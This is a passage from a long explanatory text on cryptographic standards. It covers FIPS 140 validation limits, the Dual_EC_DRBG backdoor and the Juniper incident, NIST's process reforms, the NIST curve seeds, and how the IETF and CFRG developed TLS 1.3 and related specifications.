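Some vendors have responded by making the validated part smaller. Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation* (2026) describes moving the cryptography in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, into a separate module that stays the same when engineers rebuild the rest. They can then repair most of the kernel without affecting the certificate, but less of the code goes through testing.

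### Faster reviews and automation

In 2024 the CMVP offered interim certificates, which involved a lighter review and lasted two years instead of five. The testing laboratory atsec objected that this lowered the assurance that certification is meant to provide. Lawlor (2025), of the laboratory Lightship Security, wrote that the interim certificates did not save much time either. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. NIST then began shorter reviews for simpler modules and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026.

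It missed that date, but the number of modules in process fell from 217 in August (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*). Of the 172 modules that the November list names, only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Most of the others were under review or held up by comments that the laboratory or the reviewers still had to resolve, so hiring more reviewers would remove only part of the delay.

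Automation may help with the comments. NIST has already automated the algorithm tests and the processing of entropy data, and is now extending this to the reports on whole modules. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that checks a laboratory's submission against a set of rules and immediately points out gaps and contradictions, which the laboratory has to correct before the server accepts the report. NIST was adding the system to the live programme during 2026.

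The server can check whether a report is complete and consistent, but not whether the tester read the source code carefully. Automation should therefore shorten the wait without making the tests much better at finding flaws like ROCA.

### Conformity and security

FIPS 140 testing establishes conformity: one version of a module, in a particular configuration, meets the written requirements. Security depends on whether an attacker can defeat the product by any means, including those the requirements do not mention. Infineon's key generator and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random bit generator with a suspected backdoor, both appeared in validated products.

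Much of a product also lies outside the module. NIST gives no assurance that a product uses its validated module correctly. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, a program that starts many devices and, on some, checks the signature on their software. Researchers at Binarly, a security firm that the essay's author advises, found flaws in the code that decides which bytes the signature covers. An attacker could exploit such flaws without breaking the signature scheme.

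Meeting a requirement can create a weakness. FIPS 140 requires cryptographic modules to test themselves when they start. In one validated model of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in, data left over from these tests made some of the first random values it generated predictable. The ordinary consumer model did not have the flaw.

Buyers therefore need to know what a certificate covers as well as whether a product has one. Infineon's chips were certified while their keys were open to attack. A repaired module can also go a long time without a certificate, even when it is safer than the certified version it replaces.

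## Dual_EC_DRBG and the damage to trust in standards, 2004 to 2026

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC) is a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006. Someone who knows one secret number needs only about 30 bytes of the generator's output to predict everything it will produce afterwards, including secret keys. This flaw was very probably deliberate, unlike the one in Infineon's key generator, which looks like an engineering mistake.

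### How the generator works

A random bit generator keeps a secret internal number called the state. It starts from a small amount of physical randomness. For each block of output, it updates the state and computes the block from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same steps, so the output must not reveal the state.

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Adding any two points by a simple rule gives a third point on the curve, and adding s copies of a point P gives sP. An ordinary computer can easily compute sP from s but cannot feasibly recover s from sP, as with gˣ in the Diffie–Hellman method.

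The standard fixes two points, P and Q, usually on a curve called P-256, whose coordinates are 256-bit numbers. If x(R) means the x-coordinate of a point R, the generator goes from state s₀ to state s₁ and output r₁ like this:

s₁ = x(s₀P)

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

The generator removes the first 16 bits of r₁ and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes. For the next block it computes s₂ = x(s₁P) and r₂ = x(s₂Q), and so on.

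Because P and Q are on the same curve, there is a number d for which P = dQ. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from the two points. But someone who picks d first and then computes one point from the other will know it, and can find the state from a single block of output:

1. Try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values of the 16 missing bits.
2. For each one, put the x-coordinate into the curve's equation and solve for y. About half the candidates have no solution. The rest have two, y and −y, but both lead to the same result, so the attacker keeps only one. That leaves about 2¹⁵ candidates for the point s₁Q.
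3. Multiply each candidate by d. For the correct one, d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. Take the x-coordinate of the result, which is s₂, the next state.
5. Use s₂ to compute the next output and compare it with the real one. This eliminates the wrong candidates.

The same attack works with small numbers. On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, let Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 2, the output is the x-coordinate of 2Q, which is 6. An attacker who sees the 6 finds the point (6, 3) on the curve and multiplies it by 3 to get (16, 13), so the next state is 16 and the next output will be 10, the x-coordinate of 16Q.

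Q is in effect a public key built into every copy of the generator, and d is the matching private key. No one has publicly shown a way to use this attack without d.

### Through three standards bodies

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the generator entered the standards of NIST, ISO and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO. By 2003 an ISO committee had nearly finished a standard for random number generation that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement based on an unfinished ANSI standard. It included Dual EC, with the same points P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

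NIST developed its own version, Special Publication 800-90, from the ANSI text. At a NIST workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC and claimed that it offered more assurance than faster generators. Bernstein and colleagues found no document published at the time that named the NSA as the source of Dual EC, although a private NIST email from February 2006 appears to confirm that it was. John Kelsey of NIST, one of SP 800-90's two listed authors, wrote in an internal draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" on this kind of generator. He asked for help from Johnson, another colleague or "one of the NSA guys".

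In October 2004 Kelsey asked Johnson by email where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could have come from a different procedure, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That procedure, which could derive Q from the hash of a published string, would have made it much harder for anyone to know d. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

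Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, did understand the backdoor. In January 2005 they applied for a patent that described it, along with ways to use it for law enforcement access and ways to prevent it. The US Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department, which recommended against keeping it secret, and the application became public in July 2006. Brown later wrote that he had expected publicity to make the standards bodies withdraw the default points. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the attack to the ANSI committee in 2005.

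The NSA responded that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to be able to pass validation. It said other users could reasonably generate their own points. NIST added an appendix explaining how, but advised against it. NIST also kept a rule that only products using the standard points could be validated, so a company that replaced the NSA's points could not get its generator certified for federal buyers.

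Researchers outside the committee had meanwhile also found that Dual EC's output is measurably biased. The generator removes so few bits from each x-coordinate that slightly more curve points fit some outputs than others. Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper on this in March 2006, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved the attack in May. The bias had little practical effect, but Gjøsteen argued that a generator based on number theory should not have such a flaw, since its supposed advantage was a stronger security argument. Dual EC had no other obvious advantage, and even when optimised it was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives.

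The obvious fix was to release far fewer bits per block, which would also have closed the backdoor. If the generator had removed 128 bits instead of 16, an attacker who knew d would have had 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. But NIST published SP 800-90 in June 2006 with the output length unchanged. Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the 1 February comment deadline, but NIST acted on two other late comments, one that arrived two days after the deadline and one from Johnson at the end of March.

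In March 2007 NIST changed Dual EC and made the backdoor easier to use. A program may mix additional input, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version, this often stopped an attacker who had seen only one block, because the input changed s₁ before the generator multiplied it by P. The 2007 version updates the state once more at the end of each request, so the attacker can compute that new state and then only has to guess the input. NIST said it made the change to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that without helping the attacker. But none of the attacks researchers later carried out on real software depended on the change, so it is weak evidence of bad intent.

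Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow described the backdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting it. In November, Bruce Schneier advised Wired readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard.

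Dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual_EC_DRBG, and it was the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA Security. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* counts hundreds of certified implementations. Most cryptographers had thought the matter was settled because they assumed nobody would use such a slow and suspect generator.

### What the record shows about intent

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on NSA documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described a programme costing $250 million a year that aimed to make commercial products easier to spy on, partly by influencing standards. According to the Times, the NSA had written the 2006 standard, and internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered its weakness. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC that month and reopened SP 800-90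 for comment, but the generator remained in the publication until April 2014, according to slides by Checkoway and colleagues.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. Two months later RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that the company's encryption tools sold mainly to the government and its suppliers, and that the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. His account explains why BSAFE included Dual EC, but not why RSA made it the default, since NIST's standard offered three other generators.

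Kelsey has confirmed that the NSA supplied Dual EC, and the agency said it had generated the points itself. According to Johnson's email, the NSA also blocked discussion of a safer way to choose Q. The mathematics shows that whoever chose the points could have kept d. But d is not public, and there is no public example of the NSA using it to read an intercepted message. That the agency kept d is therefore an inference, although *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) and *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) both treat the backdoor as established fact.

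The inference that the NSA deliberately built a backdoor into Dual EC is much more convincing than the innocent explanation offered in May 2014 by Richard George, the former NSA official who had worked on the evaluation of DES. George said the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard so that it could use the generator itself, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to pick their own points. But the NSA would have had no reason to pay RSA to promote a generator that it expected outsiders to ignore. A need to support existing devices also doesn't explain why Johnson could not mention a safer Q.

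### The cost of an attack on TLS

An attacker who knows d can predict the generator's output only if a product reveals enough of it. At the start of a TLS connection, a server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, and it often uses the same generator for the secret key that follows. An attacker who sees only those 28 bytes has to guess 32 missing bits, instead of the 16 missing from a full output block.

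Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, measured how exploitable Dual EC was in real TLS software. They did not know d for the NSA's points, so they replaced the points in each library with a pair whose d they knew. They then used a 16-processor cluster to time the attack.

| Library | Worst-case time to find the state |
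|---|---|
| BSAFE for C and C++ | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using earlier connections | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using one connection | about 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number and counter known | about 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number unknown | 83 minutes or more |

The differences come from small programming choices. BSAFE for C sends a 32-byte session number and the 28 random bytes from one continuous stretch of output, so the attacker always sees a complete block. OpenSSL mixes in the time, a process number and a counter. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the attack time.

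Apart from some of the OpenSSL cases, the electricity for one attack cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. An eavesdropper could record traffic and decrypt it years later. On servers that used certain signature schemes, breaking a single connection also revealed the long-term signing key, letting the attacker impersonate the server. George had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, but Checkoway and colleagues had done that a month before his talk.

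The number of people exposed is harder to estimate. A scan of eight million web servers found only 386 using BSAFE for Java, which marks its connections with a recognisable string. The scan could not detect other libraries or servers on private networks.

The researchers also found that BSAFE contained code for Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that an NSA employee had co-written in 2008. Extended Random would make each side send more random bytes, which could reduce the computation needed to attack Dual EC by a factor of up to 65,536. The stated reason for the proposal was a Defense Department request for "cryptographic parity", which the text does not define. The versions the team studied had the code switched off, and the IETF never standardised the proposal.

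The OpenSSL result in the table comes from repaired code, because the original did not work. OpenSSL's cryptographic module had passed FIPS validation with Dual EC included, but failed its own self-test whenever someone selected the generator. Probably nobody had ever run the generator successfully, unless a company had fixed the bug privately. SChannel's validated code also departed from the standard, because it computed the extra state update added in 2007 and then discarded the result. In these two cases, validation did not ensure even that the code followed the standard.

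### Juniper's changed constant

Juniper Networks makes equipment for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between an organisation's offices or with its remote staff. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what happened to Juniper's NetScreen devices by examining dozens of versions of the devices' operating system, ScreenOS.

Juniper added Dual EC in October 2008 and took two precautions that should have made the backdoor useless. It used its own Q in place of the NSA's, and it designed the software to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31. But Juniper has never explained how it chose its Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching d.

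The second precaution failed because of a programming error. The X9.31 code was in a loop controlled by a counter, and the function that fetched data from Dual EC used the same counter. That function left the counter past the loop's limit, so X9.31 never ran and the device used the raw output of Dual EC.

In the 2008 release, the random numbers that the device sends to open a VPN connection also grew from 20 bytes to 32. This reduced the number of missing bits an attacker would have to guess from 96, which is infeasible, to 16. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from going beyond 20 bytes. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes.

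By August 2012 an intruder had gained access to Juniper's source code, replaced Q, and changed the expected answer in the self-test so that the new Q would pass. Anyone who knew d for the new Q could then decrypt many recorded VPN connections. Juniper distributed the intruder's Q in official releases for more than three years, and its customers included the US government. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted three types of VPN connection.

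When NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC in 2013, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own points and passed the output through the X9.31 generator. Both claims were false by then. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code, but its first repair only restored the earlier value of Q, one of the points. It agreed to remove Dual EC after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

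Checkoway and colleagues could not identify the intruder, and Juniper refused to give further details. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper's investigators had blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit "NOBUS", for "nobody but us". The usual objection is that someone might steal the secret key. Juniper's intruder didn't need to, because replacing one constant, Q, turned a possible backdoor into the intruder's own. The change was invisible from outside, since the output looked equally random with either Q. Adding a backdoor to a sound generator would have required much larger changes, which Juniper's engineers would have been more likely to notice.

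The laboratory that tested ScreenOS certified it as using the X9.31 random number generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Checkoway and colleagues therefore urged NIST to require more thorough audits, especially of the code that produces random numbers.

### The review of NIST

In November 2013, NIST began a formal review of how it develops cryptographic standards. Its director also asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology for an outside review, and the committee convened a panel of experts and reported in July 2014, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*.

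Kelsey, who briefed the committee in May 2014, and the outside reviewers largely agreed on what had gone wrong. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. The ANSI committee was insular, and Kelsey said its "public review" was "not very public". ANSI charged for copies of its standards, which kept many researchers from reading them. NIST had also failed to act on comments that identified real flaws, and had kept poor records of its decisions. The committee Kelsey had briefed recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

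NIST adopted its reformed process in March 2016 and set it out in an internal report, NISTIR 7977. It now commits to documenting the origins of its cryptographic standards, guarding against improper influence and never knowingly concealing a security property. It promises to make every effort to ensure that outside contributions do not weaken a standard, and it encourages people to report flaws for as long as a standard is in use. NIST still makes the final decision on what a standard contains. In 2021 it began reviewing its older cryptographic publications.

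Lange's *Comments on NISTIR 7977* criticised an early draft for mostly describing existing practice. She wanted NIST to explain what had gone wrong and how the new procedures would stop an intelligence agency from influencing a standard. She noted that people had also credited NIST with the NSA's work on a digital signature standard in the early 1990s. Lange objected to NIST's claim that it had considered all the feedback on SP 800-90, because NIST had told some commenters they were too late.

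Lange asked NIST to publish every comment, name the people and organisations behind each contribution, and give reasons for every change. She also wanted NIST to state that its standards must protect users from attackers inside security agencies. The final principles partly meet these requests. They cover provenance and improper influence but don't mention the NSA or promise to publish every contribution.

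NISTIR 7977 would make another Dual EC harder to hide, since NIST would have to disclose who designed it and outside researchers would know whose constants to question. But NIST knew in 2005 that the NSA had generated Dual EC's points and that whoever generated them could have a backdoor, and it accepted the NSA's answer anyway. Besides disclosure, NIST needs staff who understand such objections and are willing to overrule the NSA.

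### ISO turns down Simon and Speck

In June 2013, three months before the newspaper reports, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two block ciphers for small devices such as sensors. Simon is designed for hardware and Speck for software. Outside researchers have studied both and found no practical attack on the full ciphers. But delegates from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected when the United States proposed them to ISO.

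Reuters reported in September 2017 that the NSA had agreed in response to drop the weaker versions of the ciphers. The ISO committee responsible for cryptography still abandoned the remaining versions in 2018. Some delegates complained that the designers had not adequately explained their choices. However, another ISO committee later included the ciphers in standards for radio tags.

The NSA had also declined to explain the S-boxes in DES, and its involvement turned out to have made them stronger. Simon and Speck may be sound as well. But after Dual EC, many delegates would no longer accept the agency's designs on trust, and a committee that judges designs this way will sometimes reject a good cipher.

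### The elliptic-curve seeds

Distrust also spread to the elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000, including P-256, on which much of the web's security depends. Each curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, and the value of b comes from hashing a 20-byte number called the seed with SHA-1. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the hash prevents a designer from choosing b first and working backwards to a seed. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and a designer who secretly knew how to break a small fraction of curves could try seeds until one produced a weak curve.

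*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analysed how much effort this kind of sabotage would take. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that public researchers had missed for more than 15 years. Two years later, Bernstein and Lange described to them how a designer who could choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds could find a curve in a hypothetical weak class. By then the IETF had approved other curves, including one that Bernstein had designed.

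The best available explanation of the seeds was a story that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician who died in 2023, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact wording. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for recovering the original text. He called the curves "a big deal" because so many systems use them.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced on 16 October 2026 that the company's AI model Claude had found where the seeds came from. Their source was drand48, an ordinary random number generator in many operating systems, which somebody had started from the computer's clock, and not a joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program tried each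 successive 20 bytes from drand48 as a seed and rejected any that did not give a suitable curve. The 1,842nd attempt gave P-256.

The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA supplied, and nobody knows why the agency left out the rest. To allow for this, Valsorda assumed that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and 16 is 2⁴, so the NSA would have had at most about 2³⁰ choices, about a trillionth of the 2⁷⁰ that Bernstein and Lange's method required.

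Valsorda considers this enough to rule out a deliberate backdoor of that kind, and now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's. Most specialists had already trusted the NIST curves. But it took 26 years and an AI model to recover a fact that the NSA could have written down in one line in 1997, and post-quantum schemes are now due to replace the curves.

Dual EC uses P-256, but the discovery does not resolve the suspicion about the generator's point Q, whose origin the NSA has described only as classified.

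## Internet standards: TLS and the Crypto Forum Research Group, 1995 to 2026

Dual EC reached its users through committees that few outsiders could follow. The IETF, by contrast, works mostly on public mailing lists, and anyone can read its drafts for free and object to them.

### How a draft becomes an RFC

The IETF publishes its specifications in a numbered series called RFCs, short for Requests for Comments. Most documents go through these steps:

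1. Someone posts an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless a new version replaces it.
2. The chairs of a working group ask whether the group wants to adopt the draft. If it does, the group takes control of the text.
3. The group revises the draft until the chairs think it is finished, and then they hold a working group last call for objections.
4. An area director, who oversees several working groups, reviews the draft, and a second last call invites comments from the whole IETF.
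5. The area directors vote on it together as the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). Any of them can hold up a document until someone answers their objection.
6. The RFC Editor prepares the text and publishes it.

Only some RFCs are on the standards track. Others are Informational, which describe something without making it an internet standard. Both kinds look much alike and share one numbering system.

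At steps 2 and 3 the chairs look for rough consensus. According to the IETF's guide, 100 people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus if the five have raised a serious problem that nobody has dealt with. This protects a small group with a good argument and makes it harder to win a decision by recruiting supporters. It also gives the chairs a lot of discretion.

Someone who disagrees with a decision by the chairs can complain to them, then to the area director, then to the IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate oversight committee. The IAB accepts appeals only within two months after a decision becomes public.

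### Repairing TLS after release, 1995 to 2014

Netscape released SSL, the forerunner of TLS, in 1995. The IETF took it over and published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. In *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, van der Merwe (2018) draws on work with Kenneth Paterson to describe the procedure in those years as design, release, break and patch.

The BEAST attack of 2011 shows how slow this could be. TLS 1.0 often used a block cipher in a mode that XORs each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The first block of a message has no predecessor, so TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the previous message, which an eavesdropper had already seen.

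Suppose that a browser encrypted a secret block P after XORing it with A, and that it will XOR the next block with B. An attacker who can choose text for the browser to send chooses G ⊕ A ⊕ B, where G is a guess at P. The browser XORs this with B, which cancels the B already there, and encrypts G ⊕ A. If the result matches the earlier encrypted block, the guess was right. Guessing a whole block this way is infeasible, but the attacker can shift the text so that only one byte of the block is unknown, which takes at most 256 guesses. The attacker then moves on to the next byte.

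Researchers had described the weakness by 2004, and TLS 1.1 removed it in 2006. But most browsers and servers still used TLS 1.0 in 2011, when Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo exploited the weakness to steal login cookies.

Many websites responded by switching to RC4, a stream cipher that BEAST did not affect. But some values appear slightly too often in RC4's keystream. An attacker who sees the same password encrypted many times can use that bias to recover the password, as van der Merwe and colleagues demonstrated against TLS. The IETF prohibited RC4 in February 2015, 14 years after researchers had published the first serious bias.

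### Analysing TLS 1.3 before release

The working group began drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014, aiming to open connections faster and stop the repeated attacks on TLS. It removed the block cipher mode that BEAST had exploited, RC4, and several other features with a poor security record. It also asked researchers to attack the drafts so that flaws could be fixed before release rather than after. In February 2016, several teams presented their analyses at a workshop on the new protocol in San Diego.

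One of those teams, Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and van der Merwe, modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, the program that Basin and colleagues later used on 5G. Tamarin proved that the draft met its main goals for any number of simultaneous connections. But it found an attack when the team added a feature that the working group was planning for the next draft, which would let a server request proof of the client's identity after the connection had opened.

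The attack uses resumption, in which two computers save a shared key from one connection and use it to reconnect. Alice is an honest user, Bob is an honest server, and Charlie is a malicious server that Alice visits.

1. Charlie connects to Bob, and they save a key. Alice connects to Charlie, and they save a different key. Charlie gives Alice's key the same label that Bob gave his.
2. Alice reconnects to Charlie using only the saved key. Charlie reconnects to Bob at the same time, and passes Alice's random number to Bob and Bob's to Alice.
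3. Bob asks the client to prove its identity. Charlie decrypts the request and sends it on to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash of the opening messages on her connection. They are identical to the messages on Bob's connection, so her signature is valid there too. Charlie forwards it, and Bob believes that he is connected to Alice.

The two connections had different keys, but Alice's signature covered nothing that depended on them. Draft 11 made the client's signature also cover the server's Finished message, a checksum computed with the connection's keys, so Alice's signature would no longer match what Bob expected. The working group confirmed and fixed the problem before any product contained the feature, whereas the fix for BEAST had to reach browsers and servers worldwide.

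The team later modelled draft 21. The main goals still held, but a client that proves its identity after the handshake receives no confirmation that the server has accepted the proof.

Early analysis of TLS 1.3 missed the Selfie attack, which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published in 2019. It works when two computers share a key set up in advance and either can act as client or server. An attacker sends a computer's own messages back to it, and the computer accepts them as its partner's. The proofs had not covered this case. But the attack affects an unusual way of using TLS, and no attack on the scale of BEAST has been found against the design of TLS 1.3.

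### What network equipment cost

TLS 1.3 was nearly final by mid-2017, but browser makers found that it often failed on real networks. Some servers dropped any connection with a version number they did not recognize. The working group had already worked around this by leaving the old version field at 1.2 and listing the versions the client supported in an extension, which old servers ignore.

Firewalls and other inspection devices were a harder problem, because many of them dropped any handshake they did not recognise. Browser makers spent months testing variants. The final version of TLS 1.3 looks like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection and includes an old message that no longer has any function, though neither change made it more secure.

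The IETF published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446 in August 2018, more than four years after the first of its 29 drafts (numbered 00 to 28). The working group could refuse changes it thought harmful. In 2016 a trade group for American banks asked it to keep an older key exchange that banks used to decrypt and inspect their own traffic, and the working group declined. But the IETF had no power to stop ETSI, another standards body, from later publishing a variant of TLS 1.3 that allows such inspection.

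### The Crypto Forum Research Group

Working group members usually know protocols better than the mathematics of ciphers, so they turn to the CFRG for help with the mathematics. The CFRG belongs to the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation. It can publish only Informational and similar RFCs, and its volunteer panel reviews documents on request. The IESG checks that CFRG documents do not conflict with the IETF's own work. According to the IESG's list of review decisions (2026), it completed this check in July 2026 for CPace, a method of logging in with a password.

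The CFRG's best-known decision concerned elliptic curves. In 2014, a few months after the Snowden reports, the TLS working group asked it to recommend alternatives to the NIST curves. The CFRG also faced distrust, because one of its chairs, Kevin Igoe, worked for the NSA. A participant had asked for his removal in December 2013, but the head of the research task force refused.

The main candidates were Curve25519, which Bernstein had published in 2006, and a set of curves from Microsoft researchers. Both were derived from stated rules, so neither relied on an unexplained seed. The two sides disagreed mostly about which prime to use and how to represent the curve. After months of argument and several polls, the group chose Curve25519 in early 2015. It added a larger curve by Mike Hamburg for users who wanted a bigger security margin, and published both in RFC 7748 in January 2016.

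Curve25519 has the equation

y² = x³ + 486662x² + x

in arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The prime is just below a power of two, which makes the arithmetic fast. RFC 7748 lists the security conditions that the curve has to meet and gives a procedure that tries small coefficients in order, and 486662 is the first that passes. Anyone can repeat the search in an afternoon. The curve also suits a simple method of computation that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, which makes timing attacks much harder.

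The RFC came ten years after Bernstein's paper. By then the remote login program OpenSSH already used the curve by default, so the CFRG was partly confirming a choice that programmers had made. Its approval still mattered for TLS 1.3, which requires all software to support P-256 and recommends that it also support X25519, the key exchange based on the curve.

The CFRG and a working group can also divide a job, as they did for group messaging. The CFRG specified Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE), a way to encrypt a message to someone whose public key is known. "Hybrid" means only that it combines public-key encryption with an ordinary cipher. The sender creates a temporary Diffie–Hellman key pair, combines it with the recipient's public key to get a shared secret, and encrypts the message with a key derived from that secret. Michel Abdalla, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published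 a scheme of this kind with a security proof in 2001, but several standards bodies then wrote incompatible versions. HPKE became RFC 9180 in February 2022, after about three years of drafts.

An IETF working group meanwhile wrote Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which specifies who sends what to whom in an encrypted group chat. Whenever someone leaves, the others need a new key that the former member cannot work out. In a group of 1,024, encrypting the new key separately to each of the other members would take 1,023 encryptions. MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree, in which everyone below a branching point knows its private key. A member can then use HPKE once per level, or ten times if the tree is in good order. The idea goes back to a 2017 paper by Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and colleagues. MLS became RFC 9420 in July 2023.

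This division of labour lets cryptographers examine HPKE once, and other protocols can then use it without designing their own encryption. Oblivious HTTP, which keeps a website from learning who is requesting a page, also relies on it.

### Who does the reviewing

NIST employs cryptographers, and its AES competition offered entrants fame. The IETF depends on people who have spare time or whose employers let them do the work. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin, a member of the CFRG's review panel, wrote in August 2024 that many of its reviews were very good but "not all are equal", and that people sometimes took them more seriously than they deserved. Patton (2024) quotes his message in a reply, *Re: Consensus call for RFC8773bis Formal Analysis Requirement*.

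Formal analysis is even harder to get. Academic teams had good reason to study TLS 1.3 while it was new, because finding a flaw would make a strong paper, but they have less reason to study an extension that changes a few lines. In January 2024 the TLS working group considered an extension that mixes a key agreed in advance into an ordinary connection. Most respondents liked it, but several objected that nobody had analysed it formally, and the group had no rule for when to require such an analysis.

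*Proposal: a TLS formal analysis triage panel* (Connolly, 2024) suggested a rotating group of volunteer experts. They would estimate whether each proposed change needed a new proof and how much work that would be, and help find someone to do it, perhaps a student. Deirdre Connolly, then a chair of the TLS working group, hoped that free research questions would attract the experts. The chairs set up the Formal Analysis Triage Team later that year.

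The team soon drew criticism. Its members could give the chairs their opinions without the group knowing who had said what, so Farrell thought the group should give those opinions less weight than public comments. He proposed that members copy the mailing list unless they had a reason not to. He also questioned why the team did not work with an existing research group on formal methods, though he admitted a bias in favour of that research group. Anonymity may make it easier to recruit experts who want to avoid disputes. But the IETF guards against bad advice mainly by letting anyone answer it, and people cannot easily question a reviewer they cannot identify.

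The chairs also decided which changes went to the team. The team's published procedure said that a change to how TLS derives keys would probably qualify, and that statement became an issue in the working group's next dispute.

### The dispute over ML-KEM without a hybrid

X25519 is a form of Diffie–Hellman, which a large quantum computer could break, so TLS needs a post-quantum replacement. The leading candidate is ML-KEM, a key encapsulation mechanism that NIST standardised in August 2024. The client sends a public key, which the server uses to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext. Only the client can recover the secret from the ciphertext.

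Browsers adopted ML-KEM in a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which runs both X25519 and ML-KEM and derives the connection's keys from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) put this hybrid and two others on the standards track as RFC 10024 in August 2026. Its substance was not controversial, although the working group disagreed at first about which of the three to recommend.

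The disagreement was over a second draft, by Connolly, that lets TLS use ML-KEM alone. In April 2025 the chairs asked whether the group wanted to adopt it, and two weeks later they announced that it did. Bernstein disputed their conclusion, and the argument was still going on more than a year later.

#### The arguments

Opponents argue that someone may find a flaw in ML-KEM, which is much newer than elliptic curves, or in the software that implements it. If that happened, X25519 would still protect hybrid connections against anyone without a quantum computer, whereas an attacker could immediately decrypt every recorded session that used ML-KEM alone. Sardar (2026), in *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, calculates the benefit. If ML-KEM has a probability p of being broken within some period, X25519 has a probability q, and the two are independent, the probability that both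 are broken is pq. If each probability is 1 percent, the hybrid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

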